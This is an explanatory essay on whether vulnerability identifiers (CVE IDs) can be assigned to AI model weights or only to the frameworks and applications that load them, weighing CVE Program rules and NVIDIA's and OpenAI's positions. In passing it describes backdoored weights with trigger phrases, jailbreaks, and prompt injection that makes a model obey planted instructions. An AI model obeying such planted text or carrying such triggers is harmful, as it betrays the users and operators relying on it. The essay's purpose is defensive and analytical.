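# Whether CVE identifiers can be assigned to AI model weights or only to the software that loads them

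## What a CVE names and what a model file contains

A CVE identifier, or CVE ID, is a public number for one security vulnerability in one or more named products. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program issued the first CVE IDs in 1999 so that software makers, researchers and system operators could be sure they were discussing the same flaw. AI systems contain a great deal of ordinary software, which routinely receives CVE IDs. They also contain trained models, whose learned numerical parameters (the weights) almost never receive them. Security specialists disagree about whether a model should be eligible for its own CVE ID or whether the ID always belongs to the software that loads and runs it.

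Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run, as a .nemo file. The company runs it on a server with version 2.3.0 of NeMo Framework, NVIDIA's toolkit for building and running language and speech models. A vulnerability scan of the server returns CVE-2025-23312, CVE-2025-23313, CVE-2025-23314 and CVE-2025-23315, because all four cover NeMo Framework 2.4.0 and earlier, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory*. The scan returns no CVEs for the model.

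That blank more likely means that nobody has published a CVE entry naming the model than that the model has no flaws. Without an entry, a scanner that works by lookup has nothing to find. Scanner vendors know about this gap. *Risks in AI models*, a documentation page from the scanner company Mend, describes CVEs as crucial to the security of machine learning infrastructure "even if they don't directly address vulnerabilities in the models themselves".

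### From a flaw to a number, and from a product to a flaw

The glossary entry for "CVE" in the CVE Program's *Terminology* begins with "Ambiguous", because people use the word to mean the number (the CVE ID), the published entry for that number (the CVE Record), the whole list or the program.

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, assign CVE identifiers. More than 530 exist, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). Many are suppliers that number flaws in their own products, and others are researchers, national response teams or bug bounty companies. Each has a published scope, and under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose scope fits a flaw best gets the first chance to assign an identifier. In many cases that is the supplier. If the flaw is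 already public and this CNA declines or does not respond for 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, directs another CNA to assign the identifier.

The CNA also writes the CVE Record. The record must identify at least one product, using information such as the supplier, product name and versions. It must also state the type or cause of the flaw, include a description in English, and link to at least one public source other than itself. It should list the fixed versions. A CVE number can be reserved long before its record is published. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republishes a copy of CVE-2025-33210 that lists "nvidia" as the assigner, 15 April 2025 as the reservation date and 16 December 2025 as the publication date.

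A scanner starts from the installed software and uses the same fields to find matching records. It first lists the supplier, product name and version of each component, either by examining the machine or by reading a bill of materials (a machine-readable list of a system's components). It then searches for records that name the same product and whose range of vulnerable versions includes the installed one. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a web server. Once a scanner has worked out that the server runs Apache 2.2.31, a simple lookup leads to CVE-2017-9788 and the advice to upgrade. Somebody still has to judge whether the flaw matters on that machine. The documentation of sbom-cve-check, a tool for comparing bills of materials with CVE Records, calls this step a CVE assessment.

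Much of this matching has depended on the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. The NVD republishes CVE Records. According to the CVE Foundation's *Improving CVE*, NVD analysts have added to these records a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a category for the type of flaw, and standardised product names that a program can match. CVSS rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 and is not used to identify the flaw.

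The analysts have not kept up with submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) has listed every CVE Record but promptly enriched only those that meet its priority criteria. These cover flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws affecting federal systems, and flaws in designated critical software, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026). A record can therefore lack the standardised product name that some scanners rely on, and that alone could cause them to miss a flaw in a little-used AI framework.

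Spring and colleagues observe that CVE IDs drive vulnerability management more than the vulnerabilities themselves do. The NVD accepts only flaws with a CVE ID, and when US federal rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually read "known" as "in the NVD". On that reading, an agency would have no duty to address a flaw in a model it runs if the flaw had no CVE ID.

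### An affected server, a flaw in a product, a type of mistake

A CVE ID identifies a vulnerability in a product, such as a flaw in the way NeMo Framework loads models. It does not identify an instance, which is a single machine or service that uses the vulnerable product. A weakness is a general type of mistake that can occur in thousands of products, such as rebuilding objects from untrusted files. Weaknesses are listed in a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE).

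CVE-2025-33212 shows the difference between a vulnerability, a type of weakness and an instance. The CVE ID identifies a vulnerability in how NeMo Framework loads models. CIRCL lists it under CWE-502, deserialising untrusted data, a type of weakness found in many unrelated products. A company running the vulnerable version on forty servers has forty instances, all with the same CVE ID and CWE number, and fixes them by upgrading each server.

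A CWE entry about AI does not mean that models now have official vulnerability numbers, though people sometimes read it that way. In 2020 Spring and colleagues could point to one CWE entry about attacks on machine learning, CWE-1039, which concerns inputs that an attacker has subtly altered to fool a recognition system. By April 2026 CWE's category *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* had four members. The additions cover failing to check a generative model's output, failing to neutralise input that ends up in a language model's prompt, and choosing unsafe settings for running a model. None of the four names a product, so a scanner cannot match any of them to a downloaded file. The CWE team also notes on the category page that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

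### Configuration, implementation, protocol, algorithm

Spring and colleagues use two independent scales, one for how specific an identifier is (instance, product or weakness) and one for the level of abstraction of the thing that has the flaw. For example, an instance can be an instance of a flaw at any level.

Configuration is the most concrete level. If an administrator lets every user write to the directory that holds a Linux machine's basic programs, the machine is open to attack even though nothing is wrong with Linux. Such mistakes do not usually get CVE IDs. Putting a model server on the open internet without a password would be a similar mistake.

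Most CVE IDs identify vulnerabilities in implementations, roughly the source code or executable that a supplier distributes. AI frameworks are clearly implementations. For example, Spring and colleagues cite CVE-2018-10055, a memory error in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library.

A protocol is an agreed way of exchanging information, and many products implement the same one. When the protocol itself is flawed, every implementation that follows it has the flaw, and a single CVE ID can cover them all, as CVE-2019-9506 does for Bluetooth. Spring and colleagues point out that assigning the ID to the protocol makes it clear that the protocol's designers have to fix the flaw.

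The most abstract level is the algorithm, where a few flaws have received CVE identifiers. For example, CVE-2004-2761 covers MD5, a method for computing a short fingerprint of a file, because attackers can construct two different files with the same fingerprint.

Machine learning has a possible example at this level too. The CERT Coordination Center, a vulnerability coordination body at Carnegie Mellon University and a CNA, published a note explaining that an attacker can force arbitrary misclassifications from classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. When Spring and colleagues wrote about the note, it had the center's own number, VU#425163, but no CVE ID.

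A trained model is harder to place on this scale. A developer distributes it as a file, so it looks like an implementation, but the file need not contain a program. Some of its flaws come from the training method and recur in every model trained that way, which suggests assigning one shared CVE ID at the algorithm level. Others could be specific to one training run. Spring and colleagues separate the algorithm (the mathematical procedure for training) from the "model object" it produces, which they regard as "fairly clearly a product" that could receive a CVE ID. They were setting up a thought experiment about what would happen if CNAs assigned such IDs, so this is evidence that the idea is coherent, not that anyone practised it.

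### What is inside an AI system

The company's server holds several things that "the model" could refer to. The innermost is the weights: long arrays of numbers that training has set. A model with 8 billion weights stored at two bytes each takes up about 16 gigabytes. On their own the weights do nothing. The computation they take part in has the form

$$y = f(x;\, \theta)$$

where x is the input, θ is the weights, and f is the architecture, meaning the sequence of operations that combines them. In one simple layer, f multiplies the input by a table of weights W, adds a second set of weights b, and passes the result through a fixed function σ, giving σ(Wx + b). A large model chains many layers, most of them more elaborate than this.

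A model file stores the weights, usually along with other data. A .nemo file, for example, is an archive with the weights, a configuration that describes the architecture, and supporting material such as the table for converting text into numbers. Some formats can also carry executable instructions. Even metadata can be dangerous if the loader handles it badly. Vulners' *CVE-2025-23304* describes a flaw in the NeMo library that lets an attacker inject code through crafted metadata in a .nemo file.

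When the company starts its server, the framework opens the file, reads the configuration, builds the architecture in memory and copies the weights into place. These steps are ordinary file handling and can fail in the usual ways. When a user types a question, the application, the product the company has built around the model, checks who the user is, adds its own instructions and perhaps some retrieved documents, and passes the text to the framework. The framework converts the text into numbers and computes f to get a score for every possible next fragment of text. It picks one, appends it to the input and repeats. The application receives the finished answer, may filter it, and may act on it by searching a database or sending an email. If the company had rented the model from a provider instead, everything except the application would run on the provider's machines as a hosted service,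 and the company would never hold the file.

Two models can have the same f and differ only in their weights θ, yet one may refuse a request that the other carries out. So the weights largely determine the model's output, while the framework determines whether the computation runs safely on the machine. Much of the later argument about CVE IDs depends on whether a given attack exploits the framework or the weights.

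A CVE Record needs a product and, in practice, a supplier, a version and a way to get fixes to users. Some parts of a model file meet these requirements better than others.

| Part | Usual supplier | Version | How a fix arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer that trained them | A release name, sometimes a dated revision | New weights, which users must download; models already derived from the old ones stay as they were |
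| Model file | Whoever packaged or converted the weights, often not the original developer | A repository revision, or only a file name | A replacement file |
| Framework | A software project or company | Numbered releases | An upgrade through the usual package tools |
| Application | The company that built it | Release numbers, or none for in-house code | A patch or a change of settings |
| Hosted service | The provider | Often just a model name, behind which the provider may change things | The provider changes it for everyone |

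CVE identifiers are easiest to assign to the framework. Weights resemble a normal product in having a supplier and some kind of version, but their developer can seldom patch one fault in isolation, because changing the behaviour usually means more training, which may change other behaviour as well. Users of a hosted service have nothing to upgrade, but the CVE Program has a tag for records whose products exist only as hosted services, so the lack of a downloadable file does not rule out a CVE identifier.

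The G7 countries have outlined a bill of materials for AI that divides the system similarly, with separate groups for models, datasets, infrastructure and system-level properties, according to TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*.

### Three meanings of "model"

In everyday use, "model" can mean the numbers, the file or the whole service, and people who disagree about CVE IDs often use the word differently. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defines models narrowly, as mathematical systems stored in "static weight files", which frameworks load and applications surround. On that definition, code that runs when someone opens a file cannot be a flaw in the model, since static numbers do not run. A security analyst who finds a hostile program inside a downloaded .nemo file would probably say that the model was malicious, and she would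 be right if "model" means the file. A customer who complains that "the model" disclosed another customer's records may well be describing an application that gave the model access to the wrong database.

The CVE Program has had the same difficulty. In January 2025 its AI Working Group was trying to settle the differences between models, systems, architecture and parameters, and a survey by the group had produced "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October the group had drafted a playbook and told the program's board that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). This may well be true, but the minutes give no count, and any count would depend on whether a hostile file, or a model that obeys instructions hidden in a web page, was classified as a problem of the model or of its surroundings.

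The CVE Program requires a "Product", a term that could include model weights. NIST describes CVE more narrowly, as a way of tying vulnerabilities to specific versions of a code base, according to a paraphrase in TechInformed's *CSA pulls AI agents into cyber controls*. A reader who relied on that description would exclude weights, because they are not code in the usual sense.

Better definitions would settle part of the dispute, though probably not all of it. Extracting the weights from a malicious .nemo file and saving them in a format that can hold only numbers removes the malicious program. But if someone trained the weights to misbehave when a certain phrase appears, an exact copy of them will misbehave too, whichever framework loads it.

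## Whether the CVE rules allow a record for a model

No CVE rule mentions model weights, so a CNA that receives a report about a model has to apply the general rules about products and vulnerabilities.

Spring and colleagues considered the question in 2020 using the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v3.0*, which version 4.0 replaced on 8 August 2024, according to the CVE Program (2024). The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. In these rules, "must" marks an obligation, "should" a recommendation and "may" a free choice. Most of the rules that bear on models use "should" or "may".

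To test the CVE rules, suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that flags attempted fraud in incoming email. A researcher finds that the model never flags a message that ends with a particular sentence.

### Weights as a product

Version 3.0 of the CVE rules treated "product" as "a broad term that includes standards, application programming interfaces (APIs), and protocols", none of which users install directly. Spring and colleagues noted that practitioners expect a product to be some kind of artificial information processing system, and added that the term "cannot be constrained much" because people apply it to whatever has the vulnerability. They considered a trained model a product. That seems right under the version 3.0 wording, since the email model looks more like a product than an algorithm such as MD5 does.

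Version 4.2.0 of the CVE rules leaves the definition of "Product" to the CVE Program's glossary, but the rules imply a broad meaning. They cite the CVE ID for MD5 with approval, so a CNA that excluded weights because they are not code would have to explain why an algorithm qualifies. The rules also count fully hosted services as products and let a CNA identify a product by dates as well as version numbers. Dates help with models that developers revise without changing the version number.

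Version 4.0 added a rule that a CNA must not decide on assignment solely by the type of technology. The CVE Program listed artificial intelligence and machine learning among its examples. The program's podcast, We Speak CVE, describes assignment under version 4.0 as technology neutral. A CNA therefore must not refuse the email researcher solely because the request concerns a model.

The technology rule is limited in two ways. CNAs first determine whether a vulnerability exists, then decide whether to assign a CVE ID. The rule applies only to the second step, so a CNA that finds no vulnerability in the email model never reaches it. The rule also covers only cases where the technology is the "sole" reason for a decision, so a CNA can still cite the technology alongside another reason.

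### Whether the flaw is a vulnerability

In 2020 the program followed no strict definition of a vulnerability and left most decisions to the CNA. Rule 7.1.1 required everyone to treat an issue as a vulnerability if the product owner considered it one. Under rule 7.1.2, a CNA that found a violation of the product's security policy should call the issue a vulnerability. Rule 7.1.3 covered reports of a new vulnerability with a negative impact, which a CNA could accept or reject. The developer of the email model could therefore have settled the matter by declaring the issue a vulnerability.

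The current CVE rules define a vulnerability in two parts. The first covers a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, the secrecy of data, its correctness, and access to it). The second covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Spring and colleagues used the wording of the second part as their own definition, taking it from the CERT Coordination Center.

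The rules do not specify whether a flaw has to satisfy both halves or whether the second restates the first. NVIDIA reads the policy as requiring a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the second half alone is enough, there is a good case that the email model's flaw qualifies, since the model's purpose is to enforce a policy against fraud and the researcher's sentence defeats that policy. A model that only gets historical dates wrong would not qualify on either reading, because the rules also advise CNAs against calling something a vulnerability if it has no security impact.

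The email researcher's biggest obstacle is probably rule 4.1.6. Under this rule, CNAs should not treat the ability to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability, and all fraud filters miss some fraud. Version 4.0 made an exception where, for example, a product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. The August 2026 revision replaced that example with two others, a fundamentally ineffective technique and a specific vulnerability in one implementation of a technique.

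The researcher would have to rely on the second of those exceptions. A sentence that gets every message past the filter looks like a specific fault in this model, whereas a single message that gets past it once looks like an ordinary miss. A CNA could extend the same reasoning to chat models that developers have trained to refuse dangerous requests, by treating the refusals as an imperfect mitigation. The rules do not mention refusals, so this is an analogy, but it gives a CNA a reasonable basis for declining to assign CVE identifiers to most ways of getting around them.

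Deliberate harm falls under separate rules. CNAs must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, but they may do so when someone has modified a product to make it malicious, for example by inserting a backdoor. They must not number vulnerabilities that somebody built in for education or research. This means that:

- A hostile program that an attacker uploads under a model's name is malware and gets no CVE ID.
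- A genuine release that an intruder has altered may get one.
- A backdoored model that a laboratory publishes as a demonstration cannot get one.

It is harder to apply the word "modified" to weights that an attacker corrupted during training, since a clean version may never have existed.

### Who decides

The CVE rules give the supplier's opinion slightly less weight than they did in 2020. If a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs "should" agree, whereas before they had to. In practice, a model developer that wanted to assign a CVE ID to a flaw in its own weights would still face little opposition. It would need to be a CNA with its models in scope, or to ask a CNA whose scope covered them.

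Suppose instead that the email model's developer is not a CNA and does not answer messages. The researcher can ask a CNA that assigns CVE identifiers to flaws found by researchers, or a CNA of last resort, which handles flaws that no other CNA covers. That CNA should make a reasonable effort to notify the developer but does not need the developer's consent.

If the developer is a CNA and rejects the report, it is harder for a researcher to get an ID without the developer while the flaw is still secret. If the developer denies that a vulnerability exists, the researcher has to use the program's dispute process. The August 2026 revision made it easier to get an ID when the developer accepts the vulnerability but declines to assign one. A researcher who is also a CNA with a suitable scope may then assign the ID or ask a CNA of last resort to do it.

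Roots can issue extra guidance on what counts as a vulnerability. In 2020 the CVE program said this let them adapt to different industries, legal regimes and cultures, and it has since added "technologies" to the list. Two Roots could therefore give their CNAs different advice about models, as long as neither contradicted the main rules.

Rule 4.4.3 is the most favourable to the researcher. A CNA that has made a good-faith effort and still cannot reach a clear decision should err on the side of assigning an identifier, so that people can identify and discuss what the rules call a "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus later forms on such issues, the program must consider updating its rules. Flaws in weights seem to be the kind of unsettled case this rule was meant for. But the rule helps only when the CNA is in doubt, so a CNA that is confident that a model's behaviour lies outside CVE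 has no duty to assign anything.

### How many numbers, and for which product

The CVE rules use the "independently fixable" test to determine how many CVE IDs a set of flaws receives, not whether they qualify for any. A developer can seldom patch weights one fault at a time, but this test does not disqualify flaws in weights for that reason. CNAs should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists.

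Version 3.0 defined a flaw as independently fixable if someone could fix it without also fixing another reported flaw, and added a note about whether a separate "code fix" was possible. Suppose researchers have found three sentences that get fraud past the email model. One round of retraining might remove all three or only one, and nobody can be sure which until the developer tries. When a CNA is uncertain whether flaws are independently fixable, it should assign a single ID, so the three sentences would probably share one.

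Fine-tuned versions of a model are harder to handle. Two hundred people might fine-tune the email model for their own languages and publish the results, and most of the new versions might pass the same sentence. If several products are vulnerable because they share vulnerable code, a CNA must not assign more than one ID. If they do not share such code, or the CNA is unsure, it should assign different IDs. The result depends on whether weights are "code" for this purpose, and on whether weights that fine-tuning has slightly changed are still shared. A CNA that answers yes to both questions publishes one record naming many products, while one that is unsure should, on a literal reading, publish a separate record for each vulnerable version. The program presumably did not intend this, since it wrote the rule for software libraries.

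Rule 4.2.14 comes closest to settling the dispute between models and applications. It covers a product that has a flaw because it uses the functionality or specification of another product, as an email application might use the fraud model. The outcome depends on whether a secure way of using that functionality exists:

| Is there a secure way to use the model? | What the CNA does |
|---|---|
| Yes | Must assign an ID to each application known to use it insecurely |
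| No | Must assign one ID for all of them |
| The CNA is uncertain | Should assign a different ID to each known vulnerable application |

Version 3.0 had nearly the same rule, and Spring and colleagues used it to explain why a flaw in a protocol can have a single ID. A secure way to use the email model might be to run a second filter after it and never release a payment on the model's verdict alone. If this is enough, the vulnerability is in any application that omits the second filter, not in the model. If no application can use the model securely, the vulnerability is in the model.

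Both those who want CVE IDs to stay with applications and their opponents can therefore find support in the rules. They disagree about whether anyone can build a secure application on a model with a given flaw. This is an engineering question, and the answer may depend on the flaw. Uncertainty about the answer favours assigning IDs to the applications, although rule 4.4.3 also makes uncertainty a reason to assign an ID at all.

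### Public availability and hosted models

Open weights pass the test of public availability. Version 3.0 of the rules, from 2020, counted a product as publicly available if anyone could buy it or legitimately obtain it, and included free and open-source products. CNAs should not assign CVE identifiers to flaws in products that "are not and were never publicly available". A model that a laboratory uses only internally is therefore ineligible, while a publicly released model remains eligible after its developer withdraws it. Models that a company offers only to approved customers are a less certain case, because version 3.0 also covered "licensable" products and the current rule has dropped that word.

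The largest change since 2020 concerns hosted services. Under rule 7.4 of version 3.0, a provider could assign a CVE ID to a flaw in a service it ran if customers or peers had to act to resolve it. Other CNAs were not allowed to assign one. If the email model had run only on its developer's servers, the researcher could have obtained a CVE ID only from the developer, which would have had no clear permission to assign one for a flaw it could fix alone.

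Version 4.2.0 of the CVE rules does not require that customers control the affected product, and it bars CNAs from basing a decision solely on whether the product is a cloud service. CNAs should disclose a vulnerability and assign it a CVE identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if it requires other parties to act or assess their risk. Customers of a hosted email filter cannot patch the model, but they may well want to recheck the messages it passed last month. A CVE Record would give them a reason to do so and a date range to check.

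The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) report that Microsoft began an initiative in June 2024 to publish CVEs for cloud flaws that required no action from users, and that Google followed with a similar one. Board members worried that other CNAs might misunderstand what these initiatives obliged them to do.

A CNA cannot use the program's tag for hosted-only products on a flaw that also affects a downloadable copy. A flaw in an open-weight model that its developer also offers as a hosted service would therefore get a record without that tag, and customers of the hosted version would have to find out for themselves whether the provider had replaced the weights.

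### The program's guidance on AI

The CVE Program has tried for some time to clarify how these rules apply to AI. By December 2024 its AI Working Group had about 30 members and had written a survey on what was "CVE-able" in AI technology. One board member considered the matter urgent because outside organisations might otherwise decide the scope of CVE in AI for the program. According to the CVE Program, in January 2025 the group was drafting a document on the program's position, which the board would review before it went to CNAs.

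The survey covered members' views and specific cases in which they would assign a CVE ID. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) describe the mixed results as surprising but give no figures. Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, drafted the notes and program staff reviewed them, so that description may not deserve much weight. The results do show that a group set up to study the question, and presumably familiar with the rules, did not agree on how to apply them.

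On 18 February 2025 the CVE Program published the group's blog post, *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities*. According to the program, the group sought comments from CNAs and from others working on AI, and the team revising the CWE entries on AI also contributed. A blog post can interpret the rules, but only the CVE Board can approve changes to them. The board has approved two revisions since the post, in May 2025 and August 2026, and the published lists of changes include nothing specific to AI.

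The CVE Program reported that the group's draft playbook of October 2025, for organisations that release products containing AI, aimed to clarify when flaws in AI systems should receive CVE IDs. The playbook concentrated on deserialisation bugs, such as CVE-2025-33212 in NeMo Framework, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that a language model follows as an instruction. Deserialisation bugs occur in the software that loads the model file. Prompt injection depends on both the model and the application, so it is a harder case for the group's view that most issues arise in applications.

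Board members asked for more precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits, and they had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. It is unclear whether the program has published the playbook since, or whether the playbook takes a position on weights. The group's remark that "most issues" arise in applications is not a position on weights, because a CNA still has to decide what to do with flaws that arise elsewhere.

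The CVE Program's AI work in 2026 has mostly concerned how to handle bugs that AI systems find in ordinary software. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets terms for AI companies to assign CVE identifiers to flaws their systems discover in other suppliers' products. The pilot supplements the CNA rules, which still apply. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) also held a forum on AI-enabled discovery, where speakers discussed duplicate reports, false positives and overworked maintainers. If an AI system finds a memory error in a web browser, the CVE Record names the browser as the affected product. An AI company's status as a CNA under the pilot therefore does not affect whether anyone may assign an identifier to a flaw in its models.

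### What OpenAI numbers

OpenAI is also a CNA for its own products and services, and its policy shows how a model developer uses the discretion that the rules allow. The policy covers technical vulnerabilities that outsiders report and that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, its data or the software it distributes (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI generally assigns CVE IDs to flaws in distributed software, including those that users have to fix themselves, but generally does not reserve them for problems on its own servers. A flaw must also be exploitable and important, and misconfigurations do not qualify.

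The policy excludes what OpenAI calls "AI model safety vulnerabilities", meaning problems of behaviour or content. Its examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), hallucinations and policy bypasses, and it directs reports of these to other channels. A jailbreak of a model that runs only on OpenAI's servers would therefore be excluded on two grounds, as a behaviour problem and as a server-side issue. For weights that users download, only the exclusion for behaviour clearly applies. The policy does not specify whether a weights file is "software that we distribute", so it is unclear what OpenAI would do if someone tampered with one.

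The exclusion for model behaviour is probably compatible with the CVE rules, because it depends on the kind of harm, not on whether the product is AI. Many hallucinations have no security impact in any case. OpenAI's reluctance to assign CVE identifiers to server-side flaws is harder to reconcile with the rule against deciding whether to assign one based on cloud technology alone. OpenAI could reply that customers need take no action, and that the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

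OpenAI's policy on its models may not be final. A CNA that documents in advance that it will not assign CVE IDs counts as having declined, so a flaw that becomes public goes to a Root. A researcher could therefore ask the Root to rule on a serious, public flaw in an OpenAI model, and the Root would have to apply the definition and the rule on imperfect mitigations to the facts.

### Permission and practice

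The CVE rules allow a record that names a model's weights as the affected product. They do not require a CNA to publish one, because almost every step toward it depends on the CNA's judgement about what a vulnerability is. CNAs have seldom published such records, and even the CERT Coordination Center published its note on classifiers without a CVE ID. The shortage of records for weights is therefore good evidence of CNAs' preferences, but not that the rules forbid such records.

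CVE records that name model weights as the affected product are hard to count exactly. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI. These categories describe the type of problem, and a record about an adversarial attack can still name an application as the affected product. A count would have to start from the product field.

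A single CNA could change the practice without a rule change by assigning an ID to a flaw in a weights file within its scope. Others could dispute the record, and the program might mark it "disputed" with an explanation, or the CNA might withdraw it. But if the board later narrowed the rules to exclude models, the new rules would not apply to that record, because rule changes are not retroactive.

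## The argument for assigning CVEs to frameworks and applications

CNAs have seldom assigned CVE IDs to flaws in model weights, and NVIDIA argues that they are right not to. NVIDIA's post gives reasons, whereas OpenAI's policy only sets out what the company will assign IDs to. NVIDIA has an interest in the answer because it publishes models, which would almost never get CVE IDs under its proposal. That is a reason to check the argument but not to reject it, particularly as NVIDIA also maintains frameworks such as NeMo, which would still get IDs.

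### Five premises and two questions

NVIDIA does not number its premises, but the argument comes to roughly this:

1. Weights are static parameters. Vulnerabilities occur in the code around them, such as session management, data handling and file loading.
2. Attacks on models mostly exploit inference (computing an output from an input) that is working as designed.
3. When such an attack does harm, the control that failed is in the surrounding software, which should have restricted access, monitored queries or filtered outputs.
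4. A CVE ID should mark a discrete, fixable weakness.
5. Numbering a property that all models share tells users nothing they can act on.

NVIDIA concludes that CVE IDs should "generally" go to frameworks and applications. The first three premises are about where the flaw is. Premises 4 and 5 are about what a CVE ID is for, so they could support the conclusion without the others. Even if a flaw were plainly in the weights, a CVE ID that helped nobody would have little point.

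NVIDIA sorts most proposed model CVEs into three categories:

- **Application or framework vulnerabilities**, such as insecure session handling, which belong to the software that wraps or serves the model.
- **Supply chain issues**, such as tampered weights or a compromised repository, which NVIDIA would track with supply chain security tools.
- **Statistical behaviours**, such as memorised training data, bias or susceptibility to adversarial inputs, which application designers have to mitigate.

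NVIDIA asks two questions about each case: whether the model failed at the job it was built for in a way that broke a security property, and whether the issue is unique to that model, so that a CVE ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects the answer to both to be no in almost all cases, with a possible exception for deliberately poisoned weights. The argument is therefore for assigning CVEs to frameworks and applications by default. Refuting it would require a whole class of flaws for which that default works badly, not just one awkward case.

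The two questions seem to cover more cases than the three categories do. If a sentence gets every fraudulent message past the fraud-detecting email model, it makes the model fail at its function and defeats a security policy. If the sentence also works on no other model, the answer to both questions is yes. But NVIDIA classes adversarial inputs as statistical behaviour and holds the application responsible for detecting them, which is odd when the model is the detector. NVIDIA could reply that no application should rely on a single imperfect detector, and the CVE rule on imperfect detection techniques would partly support that reply.

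### Static weights

Premise 1 is an accurate description, but data can be defective without being executable. Under version 4.0 of the CVE Program's rules, CNAs were to treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, and a default setting is only a stored value. Spring and colleagues use a definition of vulnerability that includes design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as possible causes, alongside software defects.

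The best reply is that someone can point to a bad default setting and say what it should have been, but nobody can do this for the weights that make a model follow an instruction hidden in an email. This flaw is hard to repair because nobody can locate it, and there may be no small set of weights responsible for it.

This reply is about repair, but a CVE Record does not need to locate a flaw that precisely. It could describe the behaviour and list the affected release. NVIDIA also does not treat being static as decisive, since it allows that poisoned weights, which are as static as any others, may warrant a CVE. The premise is much stronger for hostile code that runs when a framework loads a model file, because the values of the weights play no part in that attack.

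### Working as designed

Premise 2 depends on what "as designed" means. If it means that the framework computed f(x; θ) correctly, then nearly every model output is as designed, including those of a backdoored model. Ordinary software with a memory error also runs as designed in this sense, because the processor executes the program exactly as the programmer wrote it. The premise would therefore exclude most of the existing CVE list.

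The phrase could also mean that the model behaved as its developer intended. This test is more useful, but in many attacks the model's behavior fails it. A developer that trains a model to prioritize a user's instructions over text in a retrieved document does not intend the model to follow the document when the two conflict.

The CVE definition refers to "an explicit or implicit security policy" without specifying whose. Suppose a hospital builds an assistant on a general-purpose model and has a rule, unknown to the model's developer, that no patient may see another's records. If the assistant discloses a record, the hospital's application has broken the hospital's policy, and NVIDIA's premise gives the right result. The premise works less well when the developer makes a security claim for the model itself, for example by advertising that it ignores instructions in retrieved documents. If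 the model follows such instructions, it violates the developer's own policy, and any application using the model inherits the failure.

NVIDIA could answer that developers usually promise improved resistance rather than immunity, and that a single successful attack does not break that promise. This is a fair answer for most models today, but it makes premise 2 depend on what each developer claims.

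### The SQL injection analogy

NVIDIA supports premise 3 by comparing attacks on models to blind SQL injection. SQL is the language that applications use to query databases. Suppose a shop's website builds a query by pasting in whatever name a visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the query. In the blind version, the site never displays the query's result, but the attacker can ask yes-or-no questions (does the administrator's password start with a letter before M?) and see whether the page changes. With enough questions, the attacker can recover the data one bit at a time. The database ran every query correctly, so the flaw is in the website, which in effect let a stranger write queries.

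Databases offer a safe way to include a visitor's text in a query. With a parameterised query, the application sends the query with a placeholder and supplies the text separately. The database treats the text as a value, so it doesn't run any SQL the text contains. A developer who instead pastes the text directly into the query has made a known mistake, which using a parameterised query fixes completely.

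David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. A language model receives the application's instructions and any untrusted document as one sequence of text, and its method of predicting the next token doesn't inherently separate instructions from data. He accepts that developers can make attacks harder by putting tags around untrusted text or training the model to prioritise instructions. But these techniques only make the model tend to keep instructions and data apart, while a parameterised query enforces the separation. He thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be prevented as completely as parameterised queries can prevent SQL injection.

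Another difference is that users of a chat application normally have what NVIDIA calls raw query access, because they come to converse with the model in natural language. Visitors to a shop only need to type a name, so the shop can keep SQL away from them, and giving them raw query access to its database would be a mistake.

Even so, David C's advice partly supports NVIDIA. He classes prompt injection as an application vulnerability, which arises when developers treat a model's response as if a firm boundary separated their instructions from untrusted content. He describes the model as "inherently confusable", meaning an outsider may always find a way to trick it into using privileges the outsider lacks. So he recommends safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. He likes the rule that a model reading an outsider's text should have only that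 outsider's privileges. He suggests that a language model may be wrong for the job if a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

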